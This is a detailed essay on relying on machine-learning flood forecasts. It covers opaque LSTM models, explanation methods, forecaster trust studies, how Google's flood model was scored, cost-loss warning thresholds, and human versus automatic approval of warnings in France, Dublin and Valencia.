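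Checking and correcting a forecast is difficult without practice. Hartman worries that automatic updating may reduce the need for forecasters to understand what their models are doing. Forecasters who step in only once every few years may be least prepared when the model fails. An agency that automates the routine work should therefore have its forecasters practise on past floods, including some that the model got wrong. It should also save the original forecast alongside every edited one, with the forecaster's reason for the change, so that it can learn which kinds of correction make forecasts better or worse.

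## Relying on a model whose reasoning is hidden

An LSTM is a black box, meaning that it gives no reason for its forecasts and its users can't follow how it turns inputs into outputs. In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) study a typical LSTM, which condenses a year of weather into 256 unlabelled numbers. They argue that decision-makers can't rely on opaque predictions for life-critical warnings without a justification they can verify.

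The argument behind this view has three steps:

1. Forecasters can't follow the model's reasoning.
2. They therefore can't tell when it is wrong.
3. They therefore shouldn't rely on it for warnings.

### Testing the argument

An LSTM's reasoning is hard to follow, but so is that of many process-based models. A hydrologist can read every equation in a bucket model and still not know why the simulated river is too high. The names of a model's variables can also mislead. Where the US National Weather Service tolerates a soil model that is too wet, the model's "soil moisture" is partly a setting adjusted to make the simulated floods accurate. The advantage of a process-based model is that a forecaster who suspects the soil store is wrong can inspect it, change it and see what happens.

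Forecasters can sometimes spot a model's errors even when its reasoning is hidden. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* that the first version of Google's global model sometimes produced an artificial jump at the start of a forecast. The model used one LSTM for past weather and another for the days ahead, and the second sometimes started with memory values outside its normal range. Its output for the first few days then reflected those values returning to normal instead of the weather. A forecaster could notice the jump without knowing its cause, but engineers had to look inside the network to explain it.

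However, checking the model against a gauge can only reveal errors in its estimate of today's flow, not in its forecast for Thursday. A forecaster who knew that the model did not account for snow on the hills could object before the flood arrived.

The final step of the argument, that a service should not rely on the model because of undetected errors, does not account for the model's record. If a model has predicted nine of the last ten floods on a river with few false alarms, a service has good reason to use it, even if nobody can explain how it works.

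An explanation can't replace that record, because a plausible one may have little to do with what the model has learned. In *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used several models to estimate how much storm surge had contributed to high water at tidal gauges in Miami-Dade County. Models with some built-in physics gave similar estimates before and after training. A forecaster might have found those estimates convincing, even though they came from the models' design rather than the data.

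### When the record runs out

A track record is least informative about the floods that matter most. Suppose a model has predicted all ten moderate floods on a river. A model with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of predicting all ten, so ten successes don't rule out a fairly high miss rate.

There is even less evidence about larger floods. A 40-year record has about a two in three chance of containing no 100-year flood. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* that only about 260 of the 5,065 river basins in Google's test data had a flood of that size. Pooling many rivers gives more cases, but it can't show how the model will behave on a particular river.

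One forecaster told Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, that for extremes they would trust a physics-based model over a machine-learning model that had only one example from the county. But hydrologists calibrate process-based river models on the same short records. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Google's model did badly on large floods but did better overall than the process-based Global Flood Awareness System.

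The black-box argument is therefore weak for ordinary floods on a well-tested river, but much stronger for floods larger than any on record. For those floods, a service needs some other reason to think the model will respond sensibly. Readable equations can provide one, since a hydrologist can check that runoff keeps rising as the rain gets heavier. An LSTM can also be checked in this way to some extent. Baste and colleagues used their network's weights to calculate the highest value it could predict.

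### What forecasters ask for

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Each reviewed one of two experimental AI tools that were new to them. One predicted the type of storm, such as a rotating supercell, and the other predicted severe hail. The forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read about it while thinking aloud, and then rated it again. They also sorted each piece of information by its effect on their trust:

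| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in tests | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training data and process | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive output (storm tool only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail tool only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Use with a different weather model (storm tool only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with official hail outlook (hail tool only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

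Nine forecasters saw the storm tool and seven saw the hail tool. The published counts for training data add up to 14, not 16.

Information about a model's performance had the widest appeal, and for some forecasters it was nearly enough. One said that if a model did well, they didn't need to know what was in it. Others wanted to know how it was built. Forecasters who valued information about the developers often did so because the team included working forecasters, while others took the developers' expertise for granted.

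Before using a new tool, forecasters wanted to learn how it produced its output, what data had trained it and why it failed. During a storm they had little time for such details, and most wanted to compare the tool with similar guidance and see how its forecasts had changed. At least half thought it essential, both in training and in daily use, to know the tool's inputs and failure modes and to compare its output with observations. A long explanation of an LSTM may therefore be more useful in training than on a duty officer's screen during a storm.

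The ratings rose from between 2 and 8 to between 3.5 and 9 out of 10, although three forecasters had declined to give a first rating because they knew too little. One forecaster went from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Another said that one or two uses wouldn't be enough. Flood forecasters take longer to gain that experience, because a forecaster may see many hailstorms in a season but only one serious flood on a given river in several years.

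These results show what makes forecasters trust a model, but not whether that trust is justified. Almost every kind of information raised their trust, and neither tool was a deliberately bad one that a careful forecaster should have rejected.

Wirz and colleagues combined these interviews with 13 more, held from December 2022 to July 2023 with forecasters who reviewed a coastal fog tool. None of the 29 forecasters opposed using AI, though the researchers note that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet. The forecasters' worries included rare events, models being used in conditions outside their training data, and black boxes. One forecaster said colleagues trusted an existing blend of weather models more once they could see what went into it.

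Too much trust may be as serious a problem as too little. The researchers didn't initially tell 12 of the forecasters that their tool used AI. When the forecasters found out, none thought less of it, and some said an AI label would excite them or make them assume a product was better. Several believed that AI models constantly learn from their mistakes. But developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally, so a fault that appears in one flood may still be there in the next.

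### Dividing a forecast among its causes

Many explanation methods use Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts a peak 10 cm above the flood threshold at a coastal gauge, and a forecaster wants to know how much of that comes from rain and how much from storm surge. The method runs the model with and without each cause:

- neither rain nor surge: 60 cm below the threshold
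- rain only: 20 cm below
- surge only: 50 cm below
- both: 10 cm above

Adding rain raises the peak by 40 cm without surge and by 60 cm with it, an average of 50 cm. Adding surge raises the peak by 10 cm without rain and by 30 cm with it, an average of 20 cm. The two averages add up to the full rise of 70 cm, from 60 cm below the threshold to 10 cm above it.

The contributions always add up in this way, even when the model is wrong about how surge affects the river, so the sum is a check only on the arithmetic.

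### Concept distillation

With an LSTM, the same approach produces too many numbers to read. The network that Levinkopf and colleagues studied uses 14 daily weather and soil variables over 365 days, so a single forecast has more than 5,000 contributions. Their method reduces these to six patterns.

The researchers first grouped the contributions into seven periods, the most recent covering the last three days and the earliest covering six months to a year ago. For each variable and period, they recorded the direction and size of its influence, when it peaked and whether it was concentrated in a few days. A clustering program then sorted high-flow days with similar records into six groups. The researchers gave these provisional names, such as "delayed snowmelt", "wet-soil storms" and "convective flash flood", and a hydrologist on the team checked them against samples of the data.

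Next, a small neural network learns to translate the LSTM's 256 numbers into a probability for each pattern. A second small network uses the basin's fixed traits, such as slope and soil, to decide how much each pattern counts there:

- predicted flow = basin's base amount + (probability 1 × basin weight 1) + (probability 2 × basin weight 2) + …

In an invented example, a day is 70 per cent "flash flood" and 30 per cent "wet-soil storm". For a steep basin where these patterns have weights of 9 and 5 mm respectively and the base amount is 1 mm, the formula gives 8.8 mm of runoff. For a flat basin with weights of 3 and 4 mm and the same base, it gives 4.3 mm. A forecaster can see that the flash-flood pattern contributed 6.3 mm of the steep basin's total and ask whether that makes sense.

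The researchers tested the method on 5,203 basins for the years 2018 to 2020, using the Nash–Sutcliffe score to measure how closely its output matched the LSTM's. The median score was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a less readable neural network that used the same patterns. The LSTM's median score against measured river flow was about 0.60. The method scored above 0.7 in only about half of the basins, although some of the worst scores came from rivers whose flow hardly varied, where the score heavily penalises even small errors.

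The training examples came from the highest 10 per cent of flows, or about 36 days a year, so most of them weren't serious floods. The method might therefore explain a record flood badly, even if it explains an ordinary wet week well. If the LSTM underestimates a flood, a faithful explanation will give a sensible-sounding reason for the low forecast. Levinkopf and colleagues call this "interpretable misinformation", and they recommend showing explanations alongside the model's past errors.

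### Evidence grading

Zheng and colleagues tested whether explanations match the way water behaves in compound floods, where rain, tides, storm surge and the operation of gates and pumps can combine. For a forecast peak, their system shows how much each cause contributed, what would happen if one of them changed, and how much extra rain would bring the water to a threshold. In the invented catchment described earlier, where 47.5 mm of rain brings the river to flood level, a forecast of 40 mm leaves a margin of 7.5 mm. A duty officer could compare that margin directly with the uncertainty in the rainfall forecast.

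Nobody can rerun a real flood with more rain, so the researchers used a stormwater simulator. They ran each storm twice from the same starting point, changing one cause the second time, and gave four forecasting models the same change. Then they compared the responses:

- response ratio = change in the model's peak / change in the simulator's peak

A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the model didn't respond. On a simulated coastal network, the median ratio for an extra 25 mm of rain was between 0.71 and 0.97, depending on the model. The median ratio was 0 for all four models when the researchers raised the water level at the outlet by 30 cm, and also when they opened or closed a gate, weir or pump. They graded the rain explanations "supported in part" and the surge and gate explanations "shown wrong". The models did better on a second simulated network, where they reproduced more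 than half of the effect of its valves.

Ordinary accuracy scores would have missed some of these faults. Two of the models differed by only 0.01 in Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency when they were given the true future weather. When the researchers added rain, one of them predicted a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where the simulated peak rose, ten times as often as the other model did.

Checking explanations against observations from real rivers was much less reliable. One version of this check passed models that the researchers had deliberately broken by feeding them only half of each change. The researchers therefore classed the explanations for all six real regions in the study as "not checkable".

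The simulator is itself a process-based model of an artificial drainage network, so "shown wrong" means that a model disagreed with the simulator. The four models were graph networks and water-balance models, and a river LSTM may have different faults. An agency with a good simulator of its own river could still use the method to run the same paired tests before a flood.

### Models that track soil moisture

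It may also be possible to build a network whose memory has a physical meaning. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting*, McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues connect two models. One estimates the current state of the catchment from recorded rain, temperature and river flow, and the other uses that state to predict future flow. New gauge readings update the estimate quickly, without the heavy computation that many conventional updating methods need.

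In a synthetic case, the network's internal states correlated strongly with soil moisture and other states in a physics-based model. This could let forecasters inspect the network's estimate of soil moisture, which a standard LSTM doesn't allow. But a synthetic case can't show that the network tracks soil moisture in a real valley. Even a strong correlation doesn't make a state safe to edit, because the same number may also carry information about snow or groundwater.

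### Whether explanations help forecasters

An explanation can match a model that misrepresents the river. Even when the explanation and the model are both accurate, the explanation may not help the person on duty. The score of 0.70 for concept distillation is evidence of a match with the model, and the response ratios are evidence of a match with a simulated water system, but neither shows that forecasters make better decisions. Zheng and colleagues involved no users, and Levinkopf and colleagues leave tests with stakeholders for future work, although a 2022 testbed did give weather forecasters AI explanations.

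A useful test of explanations would include some wrong forecasts and count how often people accept them. Suppose a forecaster reviews 100 forecasts, 20 of which are badly wrong. Without explanations, the forecaster rejects ten of the wrong ones and eight of the right ones, making 18 mistakes. With explanations, the forecaster trusts the model more and rejects only six wrong ones and two right ones, making 16 mistakes. The forecaster makes fewer mistakes overall but now accepts 14 wrong forecasts instead of ten. If those include missed floods, the explanations may have made the service more dangerous.

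Levinkopf and colleagues note that authorities often tell the public the cause of a predicted flood, such as prolonged rain on saturated soil, to make the forecast more credible. If the stated cause is wrong, it could mislead residents as well as forecasters.

### Judging whether a model is ready

Li and colleagues propose judging a model by the evidence for using it in a particular service. The group includes a hydrologist at Delft University of Technology and staff of two Canadian provincial forecasting services. Their framework has four stages:

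1. Develop the model according to good practice.
2. Evaluate it with scores that reflect the service's needs, check how far the results depend on the scoring choices, and compare it with the best model already in use.
3. Test it in the setting where people will use it.
4. Deploy it.

They also call for independent review throughout.

Li and colleagues applied the framework to a 2024 paper in which Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported reliable predictions of extreme river floods. Li and colleagues objected to four choices in the paper's evaluation. Nearing's team set separate flood thresholds for the model and the river, accepted timing errors of up to two days, emphasised floods at the 10-year level or below, and compared the model only with the Global Flood Awareness System.

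Suppose a river's 10-year flood is 500 m³/s, but the model usually predicts too little flow, so Google's method gives it a separate 10-year threshold of 350. If the river reaches 520 and the model predicts 360, the method counts a hit, although the predicted flow is far too low. If the river reaches 400 and the model predicts exactly 400, the method counts a false alarm, because the prediction is above the model's threshold while the actual flow is below the river's.

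Li and colleagues rescored the first version of Google's model, using thresholds from measured flow and counting a prediction as correct only if it got the day right. They pooled the results from all basins. They scored nowcasts, which estimate today's flow, so forecasts for later days would probably do worse.

| Flood size | Missed, Google's scoring | False alarms, Google's scoring | Missed, stricter scoring | False alarms, stricter scoring |
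|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The false alarm columns give the share of warnings that were false. Li and colleagues conclude from the last row that only one in 100 of the model's warnings of a 100-year flood would be correct.

That conclusion depends on how a service uses the model. If it sends an alert whenever the predicted flow passes the model's own 10-year level, Google's thresholds are closer to what residents would experience. If it compares the predicted flow with the level at which a street floods, the stricter thresholds are better. Li and colleagues accept that model-based thresholds have legitimate uses.

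Requiring a forecast to match the exact day is harsh with daily data. If a river first crosses the threshold just after midnight and the model predicts the crossing just before, the forecast counts as both a miss and a false alarm. But a two-day allowance is too generous when it treats late forecasts like early ones, because a warning two days after the flood is useless. A service could accept forecasts that are one day early and reject any that are late.

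The criticism of the model's performance on extreme floods holds even under Google's own scoring. By that scoring, the model missed 86 per cent of 100-year floods, and 83 per cent of its predictions of such floods were false.

Local models often do better than global ones, so beating a weak global model doesn't show that Google's model should replace a well-calibrated local one. Google's model may still be valuable where no local model exists. Results can also differ by type of river. Taccari and colleagues found that Google's model had an advantage over AIFL in the largest basins, but its skill varied more in small ones.

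Google's researchers gave feedback on a draft of the criticism but do not appear to have published a reply. Li and colleagues consider one defence they see in the 2024 paper, that a model may not need to distinguish a 20-year flood from a 50-year one because aid plans often release help at fairly low flood levels. They answer that Zambia's plan uses a 20-year threshold, and that emergency services need to know a flood's size to decide whom to evacuate first.

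Flood Hub now uses a second version of the model. Cohen and colleagues report that on rivers with gauge records, its six-day-ahead forecasts are about as reliable as the first version's same-day estimates. On rivers without such records, the gain is one day. They measured reliability with Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency over the whole flow record, not by counting hits and false alarms.

Two commenters raised this problem in the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026). Oliver Konold pointed out that the 2024 paper had at least scored individual floods, and asked for results on peak flow, timing and threshold crossings. The reviewer Wenzhong Li noted that the second version's AI weather input smooths out variation, which could make the flood model underestimate peaks. That input also widened the gap in same-day scores between rivers with and without local training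 data, from 0.07 to 0.12. The second version may well predict floods better, but these results aren't enough to establish that.

### Checks before relying on a model

A service doesn't need to understand every number in a model before using it, but it should be able to answer some practical questions:

- **Does it work on our rivers?** The service should score past forecasts against its own warning levels and the lead time that residents need, and compare them with its current model. Google has released past forecasts for over a million locations, which makes a first test fairly cheap. The service should repeat the scoring with different thresholds and timing rules to see whether the answer changes.
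- **How large a flood has it been tested on?** For each river, the service should list the number of floods of each size in the test and the largest flow in the training data. It should decide in advance what forecasters will do when a storm could exceed them.
- **Does it respond sensibly to changes?** Staff can add rain, make the previous month wetter or change a dam release, then compare the response with a trusted simulator. A model that predicts a lower peak after extra rain needs investigation, however good its average score.
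- **Is the tested version the live one?** Wenzhong Li noted that Google's public code differs from its operational system. The supplier should disclose the live model's inputs, training period and known failures, and the service should repeat its tests after each major update.
- **Do the explanations improve decisions?** Forecasters should try them on past floods, including some that the model got badly wrong. If they accept more of the wrong forecasts when they can see an explanation, the service should leave it off the duty screen.
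- **Have forecasters used it in real conditions?** The service should run the model beside its existing system for at least one flood season before any warning depends on it. If the season is dry, the trial should continue, because a quiet river can't show whether the model will catch a flood.

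## Deciding when to issue a warning, with or without human approval

Even with a river model that passes every check, a flood service needs a rule for how likely a flood must be before it issues a warning. It must also decide whether software may apply that rule alone or a person must approve each warning. Human approval can prevent false alarms, but it takes time, and people sometimes block correct warnings.

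### The cost-loss rule

The standard way to set the threshold uses two quantities. C is the cost of acting on a warning, such as closing roads, moving stock and paying crews overtime. L is the loss that acting avoids if the flood comes. L is smaller than the total damage, because nobody can carry a house upstairs. If p is the probability of a flood, then:

- expected gain from warning = (p × L) − C

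Acting on a flood forecast is worthwhile on average when the probability of flooding (p) is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avoid (C/L). If a town can spend €50,000 to avoid a loss of €500,000, its threshold is 10 per cent, so a 30 per cent chance that the river will overtop its banks easily justifies acting, even at night. A hospital might have to spend €300,000 on an evacuation to avoid the same loss, which puts its threshold at 60 per cent. The hospital should therefore wait when given the same forecast, so a single public warning can't suit both.

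The size of the possible flood matters too. A 5 per cent chance of a flood doesn't justify spending €50,000 to avoid a loss of €500,000, but it does if the flood would be deep enough to raise the avoidable loss to €2 million. The Environment Agency has written guidance for incident staff in England making these decisions with probabilistic forecasts. Researchers have developed three ways for them to set a threshold: from judgement and local knowledge, from the costs and benefits of acting, or from a curve that relates water level to damage. The curve makes the fullest use of the forecast because it accounts for small chances of extreme levels.

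The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. If an LSTM's ensemble is too narrow, as in the tests with US catchments, a service that warns at a 10 per cent probability may fail to issue a warning when the real chance of a flood is 15 per cent.

Some people will ignore a warning, and Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, added the share who comply to the calculation. If that share is the same whatever the service does, the best threshold is still C/L, because people who ignore a warning neither pay the cost nor avoid the loss. But the threshold should be higher if false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. Suppose all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who act equals the share of warnings that prove correct. With C/L at 10 per cent, the best threshold is then about 37 per cent, so the service should not warn the town at a 30 per cent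 chance. Real residents may be more tolerant of false alarms, and their reaction has to be measured.

Waiting usually makes a forecast more accurate but leaves less time to act. Verkade (2011) found that earlier warnings don't always reduce flood risk more than later ones. The best lead time depends on the forecast's uncertainty and the recipient's cost-loss ratio. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* describes the same dilemma as a choice between acting on a poor forecast and taking less effective action later.

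### What a duty officer weighs

In 2014 a researcher from the University of Reading visited the Flood Forecasting Centre in England with a team that shadowed shifts and interviewed staff. The researcher described issuing a flood warning as a collaborative decision that doesn't depend on model output alone. The officer on duty may know things that a simple rule based only on model output would leave out.

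The time of day affects how much a warning can achieve. If a river may flood at four in the morning, an officer might issue a warning at nine the evening before, even if the forecast is still fairly uncertain. By two in the morning the forecast will be better, but most people will be asleep and will have less time to move their cars.

The number of people exposed to a flood can change within hours. A riverside campsite may be full on a holiday weekend and empty the week after. *When to issue a flood warning* (2014) notes that exposure and vulnerability change while the forecast is still developing, and tries to account for both in the decision to warn. It also includes the gain or loss in the forecasting authority's reputation.

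Recent false alarms are a reason to be cautious about issuing another warning if residents have stopped responding, but a poor one if the officer mainly wants to spare the agency embarrassment. Observers, and sometimes the officer, find it hard to tell which motive is behind the decision.

Partners' readiness determines how people can act on a warning. If a rescue team needs two hours to assemble, the officer can phone the team while the probability of flooding is still low, long before a public warning is justified. The call takes little effort and makes the later warning more useful.

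Most of these considerations can be expressed as changes to C, L or the share of people who comply. Software could use them if somebody supplied the figures, for example by linking it to the campsite's bookings. The officer's advantage is knowing about things nobody has entered, such as a wedding in a marquee by the river or a rest centre with no heating.

### What a review is worth

In an invented example, an automatic system sends ten alerts, and floods follow four of them. Acting on an alert costs €50,000 and avoids a €500,000 loss if there is a flood. Acting on all ten costs €500,000 and avoids €2 million in losses, for a net gain of €1.5 million that a human reviewer would have to improve on.

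| Arrangement | Alerts sent | Floods warned of | Loss avoided per flood | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | 10 | 4 | €500,000 | €1.5 million |
| Reviewer removes four false alarms without losing useful time | 6 | 4 | €500,000 | €1.7 million |
| Reviewer removes four false alarms, but the delay makes action less effective | 6 | 4 | €350,000 | €1.1 million |
| Reviewer causes no delay, but stops one true alert as well as four false alarms | 5 | 3 | €500,000 | €1.25 million |

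The reviewer in this example is quite skilled, stopping four of the six false alarms, but stopping one true alert loses more than this saves. Each false alarm stopped saves €50,000 and each true alert stopped loses €450,000, so to save money overall, the reviewer has to stop more than nine false alarms for every true alert stopped.

An officer reviewing an alert should therefore cancel it only if the chance of a flood is below 10 per cent. An officer who is 80 per cent sure that an alert is false should still let it through. That may feel wrong to someone whose job is to catch errors, and an agency that asks officers to "confirm" each alert may encourage them to set a much higher threshold.

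The reviewer can also add warnings for floods that the system missed. Finding one such flood is worth €450,000, as much as removing nine false alarms. A performance record that counts only cancelled alerts would leave out these added warnings, which may be the reviewer's most valuable work.

The acceptable delay is easier to calculate. In this example, the review is worthwhile as long as acting after it still avoids more than €450,000 in losses per flood, so the delay can reduce the benefit by at most a tenth. If the benefit falls steadily to zero over the lead time, a river with 90 minutes' notice allows nine minutes for the review, and a river with 13 hours' notice allows 78 minutes. In practice, the benefit doesn't fall so evenly, since people can often move a car in the last half hour but can't empty a warehouse. Even so, a review that does little harm on a large river may take too long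 on a small one.

### Vigicrues Flash

France has made different choices for its fast and slow rivers. On the main rivers, people assess the risk. Belleudy (2021), in *Le dispositif Vigicrues Flash*, describes 17 regional forecasting services with 200 to 250 staff, supported by a national centre of about 35 people in Toulouse. The services publish a risk level at least twice a day for about 23,000 km of river, which covers 75 per cent of the people living in flood zones.

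The manual routine for issuing flood warnings is too slow for many small rivers. Janet (2017), in *Vigicrues Flash*, lists the steps: analysing the situation, preparing forecasts, writing bulletins, passing on the information and having the authorities raise the alarm. On some rivers the flood can arrive before the last step. In March 2017 the French environment ministry therefore launched Vigicrues Flash, which sends warnings for small rivers without human approval.

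The system contains a simple process-based model, not machine learning, but it shows what happens when a country removes approval from the first alert. It works as follows:

1. Radar and rain gauges supply a new map of rainfall every 15 minutes.
2. In each grid square, a model with two stores converts rain into runoff. One store represents the production of runoff and the other its transfer towards the river. The model then adds up the flow from all the squares upstream, with no allowance for travel time along the channel.
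3. Software compares the result with two thresholds, for a "high" and a "very high" flood.
4. If the flow is likely to pass a threshold, the system sends a voice message, text or email to subscribers in the municipalities concerned. The warning is valid for six hours, and subscribers receive another if the risk gets worse or lasts longer.

Piotte, Montmerle and colleagues (2021) explain in *Les évolutions du service d'avertissement sur les pluies intenses et les crues* that the thresholds come from the same model's simulations of past flows. Like the model-based thresholds in Google's scoring, they compensate for a model that always predicts too little flow, but they can't correct a radar error in a particular storm.

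The model uses rain that has already fallen, so the warning time is roughly the time the catchment takes to respond. Software first excludes rivers that respond in less than about an hour and a half, catchments smaller than 10 square kilometres, and those where limestone caves, snowmelt or dams strongly affect the flow. Regional forecasters then review the resulting list, using their knowledge of the terrain, questioning the automatic criteria and considering what local people need. They exercise this judgement months before a flood, when they have time to think.

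People also decide how to respond to the alerts. Mayors, prefects (who represent the state in each department), groups of municipalities and network operators can subscribe. Météo-France's September 2025 brochure, *Avertissement de pluies intenses à l'échelle des communes (APIC) et Vigicrues Flash*, says members of the public can look at the warning map but can't subscribe to the alerts. A mayor who gets a message at night still has to decide whether to wake anyone else. Janet describes the message as a warning that a flood is possible and says it doesn't replace watching the river.

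This makes false alarms much cheaper. If a mayor's first response is to send someone to look at the bridge, C might be €500 instead of €50,000. Against an avoidable loss of €500,000, the alert is worth sending at a probability of 0.1 per cent. *A new French flash flood warning service* (2016) shows that the designers accepted some false alarms and missed floods from the start so that local crisis managers would have some early information. Janet confirms that the ministry tuned the system to limit missed floods, which meant accepting more false alarms.

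The service covered about 10,000 municipalities at its launch and more than 11,400 by September 2025. Godet, Payrastre and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the French Flash Flood Warning System Using Hydrological and Impact Data*, assessed its first seven years using river gauges and surveys made after floods. They tested thresholds from the 2-year to the 1,000-year flood and found a mean critical success index of 40 to 70 per cent. The index can be converted into errors per hit:

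- errors per hit = (1 / CSI) − 1

At 40 per cent, the system makes three errors (misses or false alarms) for every two correct warnings, and at 70 per cent it makes about three for every seven. This is a respectable result for small rivers, most of which have no gauge, and the researchers think the service could expand without losing accuracy.

The warnings performed worse when judged against official decrees recognising a natural disaster in a municipality, and many then counted as false alarms. Some of those rivers may well have flooded fields without damaging anything, so the model could have predicted the flood correctly even though the warning was of little use to the mayor.

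Better software can remove some of these false alarms. In *Evaluating the added value of impact-based models for flash flood detection*, Godet, Gaume and colleagues (2025) added damage estimates to a flow-based system covering about 20,000 km of rivers in the French Mediterranean region. They checked the results against disaster decrees, insurance claims and fire service records. For stretches of river about 2 km long, the new model produced a sixth as many false alarms. The improvement was much smaller for whole municipalities, the level at which Vigicrues Flash sends its messages. To benefit fully, the service would have to tell a mayor which part of town is at risk.

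The results show that a fully automatic first alert can be good enough for a national service to keep and extend, but not whether human approval would improve the French warnings. The evaluation did not compare these warnings with alerts reviewed by duty officers, so nobody knows how many false alarms or true alerts the officers would have stopped, or how many minutes they would have taken.

### Systems that give more notice

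A pilot of an AI flood warning system in Dublin should leave more time for human review. Dublin City Council and the infrastructure company EMR have built the system, which uses ten years of past data, river levels, rainfall patterns and forecasts from Met Éireann, the Irish weather service. Costa (2026) reports in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin City* that it could provide 13 to 21 hours' notice, which the council says would give staff and response teams more time to prepare. South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide* reports that the early warnings are for homeowners as well as council staff.

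Council workers and homeowners need different warning thresholds. Council workers can clear a drain or test a pump on a doubtful alert and lose little if no flood comes. A homeowner who takes a day off work to move furniture loses more, and might not do it again after two false alarms. The council could send early alerts to its staff automatically and have an officer review those for homeowners. With 13 hours' notice, a 20-minute review would take less than 3 per cent of the available time.

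The pilot also has to fit in with national information. On 2 December 2026, Met Éireann introduced colour-coded maps of possible flood levels for counties and coastal areas over the next three days, according to The Irish Times' *New flood forecast service launched by Met Éireann* (2026). If the map shows little risk but the council's AI predicts a major flood, someone needs to resolve the difference before the message goes out, or at least explain it, so that residents don't have to work out which to believe.

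The pilot could help the council decide, at little cost, whether warnings should need human approval. For every event, the council could record what the software would have sent and when, and what an officer decided and when. After enough floods and false alarms, it could put its own figures into a table like the one above.

*Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) announced Google's forecasts of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. Google trained the model with data from news reports, which helps because few city streets have a gauge. But journalists don't report every flood, so the model could underestimate the risk in places with little news coverage.

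Flash floods usually come within six hours of heavy rain, so predicting one a day ahead depends on forecasting where the rain will fall. A day-ahead prediction is enough to justify low-cost steps, such as putting a crew on standby, but is often too uncertain to justify closing a city centre. Google has sent river flood alerts directly to phones and shown them in its search engine and maps. When a forecast goes straight to residents, local officers can't add what they know about particular places, such as an underpass or a campsite. Whether a company should be able to send alerts directly also depends on who has the legal authority to warn.

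The European Flood Awareness System notifies public authorities when at least half of its ensemble runs exceed the river's 5-year flood level two to seven days ahead. Under the cost-loss rule, this fixed 50 per cent threshold is right for an authority whose cost of acting is half the avoidable loss. An authority that could put staff on standby for a tenth of the avoidable loss would need a threshold of 10 per cent.

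Machine learning can replace both the river model and that rule. For floods two to four days ahead, a neural network trained on past European forecasts and measured flows at four Dutch river stations outperformed a reconstruction of the current rule. The test didn't include the people who receive the notifications, and four stations in one country are a small sample. The result is still useful because researchers have seldom tried to automate the decision to notify.

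Training such a system requires knowing which past notifications were right, but records are sparse. Officials gave feedback on only 23 per cent of the European system's notifications, and about 65 per cent of those matched a flood. Officials may be more likely to reply when a flood occurs than when none does, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

### Warnings drafted by language models

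A service can also use AI to write the warning and let a person decide whether to issue it. Community HydroAgent already drafts bulletins, and participants in the DelugeAI workshop proposed a similar division of work.

Janet listed writing the bulletin among the steps that are too slow for small rivers. If a language model produces a draft in seconds, an officer can spend the time saved on deciding whether and whom to warn. The model can also prepare versions for drivers, campsite managers and people who speak different languages.

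Unclear wording in warnings has led to deaths. Tran, Huan and colleagues recount in *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions* that forecasters accurately predicted Typhoon Haiyan's 2013 landfall in the Philippines two days ahead, but many residents didn't understand the term "storm surge". A language model could have suggested a plainer phrase, or it could have repeated the official term because official warnings are usually written that way.

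In Northumberland, in northern England, the engineering firm Arup is writing the messages for a flash flood pilot with local people, according to the Local Government Association's *Northumberland County Council*. Residents can tell the writers which names they use for a road or a stretch of river, and which instructions they could follow. Doing this before a flood produces tested templates that software can fill in later.

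Errors are harder to notice in fluent text. Suppose flooding is forecast for the lower part of a village after 22:00, but a language model drafts a warning for people in the upper part to leave by 23:00. An officer who reads the message for style may approve it. It is safer for ordinary software to copy the place, time, expected depth and recommended action from the forecast and flood plan into separate fields. The language model then writes only the surrounding sentences, and the officer checks the four fields against the forecast and plan.

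A fixed template would be simpler and just as fast, so it is the right baseline for judging bulletins written by a language model. Community HydroAgent's scores for river forecasts can't show whether residents would understand its bulletins or whether officers would catch its mistakes. Before using a language model for live warnings, a service should give its officers drafts with deliberate errors and measure how many they catch and how long they take.

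### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. That morning, Spain's meteorological agency had a red warning for rain, its highest level, in force for parts of the province, and the University of Valencia had already cancelled the day's classes because of the forecast.

The river readings were more confusing. Many of the victims lived near the Poyo ravine, which is often dry. The Júcar basin authority, which runs the gauges, emailed the regional emergency centre when flows changed. Around midday it reported a flow of 264 cubic metres per second in the ravine. At 16:13 it reported that the flow had dropped below 30. Its next email about the ravine, at 18:43, gave a flow of 1,686. The regional government later blamed the two-and-a-half-hour gap between those emails. The basin authority replied that its live readings had been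 available throughout.

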